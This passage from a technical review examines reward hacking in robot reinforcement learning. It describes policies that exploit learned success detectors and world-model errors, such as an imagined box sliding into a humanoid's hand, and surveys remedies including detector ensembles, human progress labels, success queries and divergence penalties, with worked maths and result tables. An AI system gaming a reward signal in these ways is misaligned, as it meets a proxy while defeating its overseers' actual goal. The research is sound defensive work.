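Xu and Denil's gate withholds doubtful rewards while the policy trains. A designer can instead give the reward only when several reward models agree, have people label the behaviour that exploits the reward model, or penalise the policy for deviating from a reference policy.

### Two detectors for one plug

The plug detector that Vecerik and colleagues trained compressed each image from a camera in the robot's hand into eight numbers, and two further layers used these to compute the probability that the plug was in the socket. The policy also received the eight numbers, along with its joint readings, because it needed them to find the socket, which moved by 2 to 4 cm between episodes.

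This may have made the detector easy to exploit. The eight numbers completely determine the detector's output, so a policy that receives them can learn which values trigger a false positive and steer towards those. Vecerik and colleagues assume that their agents exploited the detector this way. The delusions stopped after the researchers trained a second detector, set the reward to 1 only when both outputs exceeded 88%, and gave the policy only the first detector's numbers.

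The task suited this remedy. Each episode began with the plug already in the gripper, about 5 cm from the socket, and ended if the arm moved or turned too far. The hand camera therefore recorded a narrow range of scenes, and a few minutes of teleoperation could cover much of that range, including plugs that were not inserted. With good coverage, the remaining errors are more likely to come from chance differences in how one network was trained. If each detector accepts 1% of failures and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.01% of failures. If half of the failures accepted by one detector are also accepted by the other, both accept 0.5%, and the policy may need only one of those failures to exploit.

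The second vote was added at the same time as the features were hidden from the policy, so it isn't clear which change helped. Hiding the features is not enough in general, because Xu and Denil's policies received no image features and still exploited their reward models. The most reassuring result is a long run on the clip task, in which success rose to 98% over 30,000 steps (about eight hours, including resets and learning) and never deteriorated. However, if the detectors also decided which episodes counted as successes, an error shared by both detectors would not show up in the success rate.

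### Errors that every member shares

Write the error of the $k$-th model in an ensemble as

$$e_k(s)=c(s)+u_k(s)$$

where $c$ is common to all the models because they learned from the same data, and $u_k$ comes from accidents such as the random starting weights. A policy that receives the lowest prediction faces the error $c(s)+\min_k u_k(s)$. If the $u_k$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, taking the minimum of five models lowers the prediction by $1.16\sigma$ on average, and taking the minimum of 100 lowers it by $2.51\sigma$. With $c=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, five models still overestimate the reward by 0.38 and a hundred by 0.25.

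The walker's policy improved and then deteriorated under an ensemble minimum. It probably deteriorated because $c$ was large, since every network had learned from the same recordings of walking.

Ensembles do better when the errors are accidental. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The first policy, which collected the training data, mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data barely covered the outer one. McKinney and colleagues then froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

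They attribute the failures to spurious high rewards outside the data, which they also call reward delusions. The ensemble probably benefited from how the grid was encoded, with a separate input for each cell. The weights attached to an unvisited cell stayed near their random starting values, so the false peaks fell in different cells in different networks. Averaging five independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 45% of that of a single error. Camera images are not separated in this way, since a new image shares most of its visual features with old ones, and networks trained on the same images tend to extrapolate similarly.

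Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy in a recent robot experiment. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) trained policies inside *world models*, networks that predict what a robot's camera will record after each command. Two of these models each made eight predictions for recorded episodes of a humanoid robot. The spread among the eight was only 0.275 times the actual error in the smaller model and 0.665 times in the larger one. These predictions were repeated samples from one network, whereas a reward ensemble combines several networks, but an ensemble's predictions can also agree closely and all be wrong.

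A strict ensemble can also underrate good behavior. If a robot discovers a new and better grasp, the networks' reward estimates for it will probably differ, and the minimum will be too low.

### Grading the episodes that went wrong

New labels can remove the shared error $c$ because they change the data that caused it. Cabi and colleagues start with a policy that has exploited the reward model on the robot. Annotators draw progress curves for some of the episodes that contain the delusion. The researchers then retrain the reward model with these curves added and use it to train a new policy.

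The reward model learns from two losses. Let $s(x)$ be the height of the annotator's curve at frame $x$, between 0 and 1. For two frames of the same episode whose curve heights differ by more than 0.2, with $x_q$ the better one, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\;r_\phi(x_t)-r_\phi(x_q)+0.1\}$$

This is zero once the prediction for the better frame is at least 0.1 higher. A second loss separates success from everything else:

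$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;0.9-r_\phi(x)\} & \text{if } s(x)>0.85\\ \max\{0,\;r_\phi(x)-0.7\} & \text{if } s(x)<0.85\end{cases}$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$. Suppose the model predicts 0.95 for an arm that hides the blocks, and the annotator draws the curve at 0.1. The success loss is 0.25, which adds 2.5 to the total, so training pushes the prediction down strongly until it reaches 0.7.

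Below 0.7, only the ranking loss can push the prediction lower, and that requires a better frame in the same episode. If the arm covers the blocks from start to finish and the curve is flat, there is no such frame, so a prediction of 0.69 incurs no loss, although genuine success need only score 0.9. The network may well generalise to a lower value from other episodes, but the losses don't require it to. A delusion that scores 0.69 per step and that the arm can reach quickly could still yield a higher return than a slow success.

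Cabi and colleagues typically needed two or three rounds per task before they judged the predictions satisfactory. By the end, people had graded 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The reward models then labelled the rest of each dataset, which contained about 37,000 episodes and over 190 hours of data. Each new model relabels the whole history, replacing any false rewards from its predecessor. If a program stored rewards permanently, those false rewards could remain in the data.

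The stacking policy from the first round picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. In the final tests, the policy stacked in 60% of trials with ordinary objects and 40% with objects it had never seen. The robot data also grew between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the corrected rewards.

The same team ran a faster version for inserting a USB plug, in which a person refined the reward while the policy trained. It started from 100 graded demonstrations. With about 65 more curves per run, the robot passed 80% success within eight hours.

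### Asking about apparent successes

Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model that learned only from comparisons collected at the start of policy training. A program supplied these comparisons using the true reward. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy soon behaved in ways the comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

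Someone still has to decide which episodes people should judge. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, but found that this impaired performance in some tasks. This method also cannot detect an error that every model shares, because the models do not disagree about it.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used a more direct rule. At fixed intervals, the program takes the states visited since the last question, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success, and asks a person whether it is a success. They reasoned that a policy exploits false positives, which can occur only in states with high predictions. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked poorly, because it used questions to improve the classifier in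 states that training gave the policy no reason to visit.

They tested this on three tasks with a physical arm, using 80 images of success for each task. One variant added the person's answers to the classifier's training data. Another used no answers from the person and treated all the robot's states as failures, much as GAIL does. A third combined the two. The table shows success over ten trials.

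| Task | Classifier trained in advance | With questions | Robot's states as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Used alone, the questions help mainly when the answer is "no", which turns a false positive into a labelled failure. In the combined method, a "no" adds nothing because the program already counts that state as a failure. A "yes" helps by adding one of the robot's own successes to the positive examples, which counteracts the tendency to reject such successes. Ten trials per method don't show how much the results vary between training runs, but in simulation the combined method was also the best or joint best on all three tasks, over five runs each.

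A person can correct only the errors visible in the image. They would still label the gripper that hovered in front of an object as successful, no matter how many labels were requested.

Waiting for the robot to find a delusion can also be dangerous. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, looked for delusions in advance, in a simulated world where an agent collects apples and must not fall off a ledge. They trained a world model on people's explorations. They then computed how each action in an imagined episode affected the predicted reward, and adjusted the actions to make that reward as high or as low as possible. People graded 200 of these imagined episodes, and a new reward model learned from the grades. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than an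 ordinary learner's. The search can find only delusions that the world model can depict, and a world model can have errors of its own.

### A humanoid and an imaginary box

Amigo and colleagues ran into that problem in 2026. Their Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a dexterous hand, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The policy trained entirely inside a world model built from 16.5 hours of recorded play, with a reward model that scored the generated images.

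The policy found ways to get the box without grasping it. In one imagined episode, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The world model predicted these impossible events, and the policy received reward for them. They are not reward delusions in the strict sense, because a reward model that gives a high score to an image of a held box may be scoring the image correctly.

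The repair resembles Cabi and colleagues' cycle, except that most of the correction comes from the physical world. The team ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box didn't move, and added the recordings to the training data. They then fine-tuned the world model and trained a new reward model. After seven such rounds and 4.4 hours of new recordings, the world model no longer made these two errors. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy that imitated demonstrations managed 7, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage or show how much of the success was due to the corrections.

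Some robots should not run a policy that has learned to rely on impossible physics. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes that people instead compare two imagined clips and choose the more physically realistic one. The wording of the question matters because someone asked which clip is better at the task might choose one in which the agent passes through a wall and arrives sooner, and that label would reinforce the exploit.

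The method is still far from being usable on robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it mostly on small puzzles, with a program in place of human judges. Learning a world model from scratch took around a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where an ensemble of world models disagreed, raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 88% to 97%. Christiano and colleagues' human judges needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a million comparisons would take at least 800 hours, and 1,600 would take about two.

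### What correction costs, and whether it ends

The amounts of labour differ widely. The table combines reported figures with two estimates.

| Study | Labels for one task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 images, 25 to 75 answers | 1.5 to 4 hours of robot training |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated bodies | 700 comparisons | About 35 to 60 minutes of judging (estimate) |
| Cabi and colleagues, stacking | 1,201 graded episodes | Up to 20 hours of drawing (estimate) |
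| Rahtz and colleagues | 700 graded clips | 10 hours of grading, 160 of exploring |
| Amigo and colleagues, humanoid | Human labels for the reward model | 4.4 hours of corrective recordings, after 16.5 of play |

The first estimate uses the time per comparison. The second assumes that an annotator grades one 200-frame episode a minute, at the slow end of the "hundreds of frames" that Cabi and colleagues report. These estimates suggest that labelling is practical for a single task, but repeating it for each new task, camera position or set of objects could take much more time.

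It is harder to say whether the cycle ever ends, but the earlier bound on regret gives a test for when it can stop. The current policy has zero regret if the model scores it correctly, the model doesn't underrate the best possible policy, and no other policy earns more pseudo-reward, so people don't need to correct all of the model's errors. They can check the first condition by watching the robot, and a few good demonstrations give some evidence about the second. The third is the hardest to check, because a learner that has stopped improving may have missed a delusion that a longer or different training run would find.

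McKinney and colleagues tested learned reward models on HalfCheetah by using them to train new policies. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, while a program used the true reward to supply preferences between segments of the policy's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch, with ten reward models per setting and five new policies per reward model. When the first policy trained for longer between rounds of labelling, with the same number of comparisons, it performed better but the new policies performed worse.

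They suspect that the labels became too concentrated on good behaviour. With 8 million training steps, nearly all the compared segments had high true rewards, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range. A new policy starts out behaving badly, and the reward model from the longer run had learned little about bad behaviour. The failure might therefore be a lack of guidance for new policies rather than a delusion. In either case, the reward model worked for the policy trained alongside it but did not reliably describe the task. Keeping old labels, and continuing to collect some on poor behaviour, should help.

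Later evidence is more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that corrected rewards mostly still worked for new policies trained with different random seeds. Longer training improved the result in an epidemic simulator, but in the insulin simulator, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the policies used during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as those earlier policies.

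A repair can also damage parts of a model that worked. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues fine-tuned a world model of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban on comparisons from randomly chosen situations, its average prediction error rose from 0.038 to 0.043. When they chose situations where the ensemble disagreed, the error fell to 0.026 instead. It is also unclear from the humanoid's seven rounds whether the exploits were running out. The new recordings grew from 0.19 hours in the first round to an hour in the fifth, then shrank to 0.43 hours in the last, but this may reflect how much the team chose to collect as much as how many exploits were left.

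### Penalising distance from a reference policy

One can also leave the reward model's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy according to how much the states and actions it visits differ from those of the base policy. Their bound, given earlier, guarantees that true return improves when the gain in pseudo-return is large enough relative to this difference.

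Penalising differences in action probabilities is easier, because a program can compute them directly from the two policies. But small differences in action can accumulate, as in the earlier insulin example. Suppose the reference policy moves a hand up or down at random, by an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 mm per step. After 400 steps, the hand's height has a standard deviation of 20 mm. A second policy moves in the same way but with an upward bias of 0.1 mm per step, so its hand ends 40 mm higher on average and may be out of the camera's view. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means $m$ standard deviations apart, the $\chi^2$ divergence is $e^{m^2}-1$. This is 0.01 for a single action and about 54 for the final height.

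The visited states have no such ready formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the two policies' experience apart. Its output $\hat d(s,a)$ estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$, and the policy trains on

$$r'(s,a)=r_\phi(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\;e^{\hat d(s,a)}$$

where $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is the current estimate of the divergence. A state that the new policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy contributes 99 to the $\chi^2$ average. It would contribute only $\log 100\approx4.6$ to the KL divergence, the usual choice for language models. This makes $\chi^2$ the stronger deterrent against the rare states where severe delusions tend to be.

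The table gives the median true return over five runs in four simulated environments, using $\chi^2$ penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
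| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the epidemic and insulin simulators, penalising visited states and actions improved on the base policy, while penalising actions did not. In the traffic simulator, the two penalties performed similarly. In each case, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which the designer of a real robot could not do. All four proxies were hand-written formulas. With a reward learned from camera images, the discriminator could rely on irrelevant details, as GAIL's does.

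The penalty helps little if the reference policy already fails in the same way. Before reinforcement learning, the drawer-opening robot pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes and succeeded in 17.2%. Measured over whole episodes, a policy that repeated only the wrong-drawer episodes would have a $\chi^2$ divergence of $1/0.141-1=6.1$ from the reference policy, compared with 4.8 for one that repeated only the successes. The penalties would be similar, so the reward model would still have to distinguish the two outcomes.

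### What closeness costs

A policy that must stay near its reference may be unable to improve on it much. In the insulin simulator, the penalised policy improved on the base policy by 86% as much as a policy trained on the true reward did. The figure was 84% in the traffic simulator but only 11% in the epidemic simulator, presumably because good epidemic control involves situations that the base policy seldom produced.

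Pure imitation is the extreme case, in which the policy's only goal is to stay close to the demonstrations. On Vecerik and colleagues' plug-insertion robot, the imitating policy succeeded in about 40% of trials with the flexible clip and a moving socket, while reinforcement learning reached 77%. With a fixed socket, the policy trained by reinforcement learning inserted the clip in about 3.2 seconds, compared with 7.3 for the human demonstrator and 7.6 for the imitating policy. When Amigo and colleagues had a four-legged robot push a cube into a football goal, their policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The imitating policy succeeded in 6, even counting trials in which it brought the cube just short of the goal. Amigo and colleagues' objective had no imitation term, so nothing kept their policies close to the demonstrations. On the humanoid, this freedom also let the policy find the exploits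 that took seven rounds to correct.

Vecerik and colleagues compromised by letting the constraint fade. The actor's objective included a term for imitating the demonstrations, with a weight that shrank as $e^{-S/500}$ after $S$ steps on the robot. By 2,000 steps, when the policy had overtaken the imitator, less than 2% of the original weight remained. The demonstrations guided the robot early in training, when the critic was least reliable. After that, protection against false positives depended on the two detectors.
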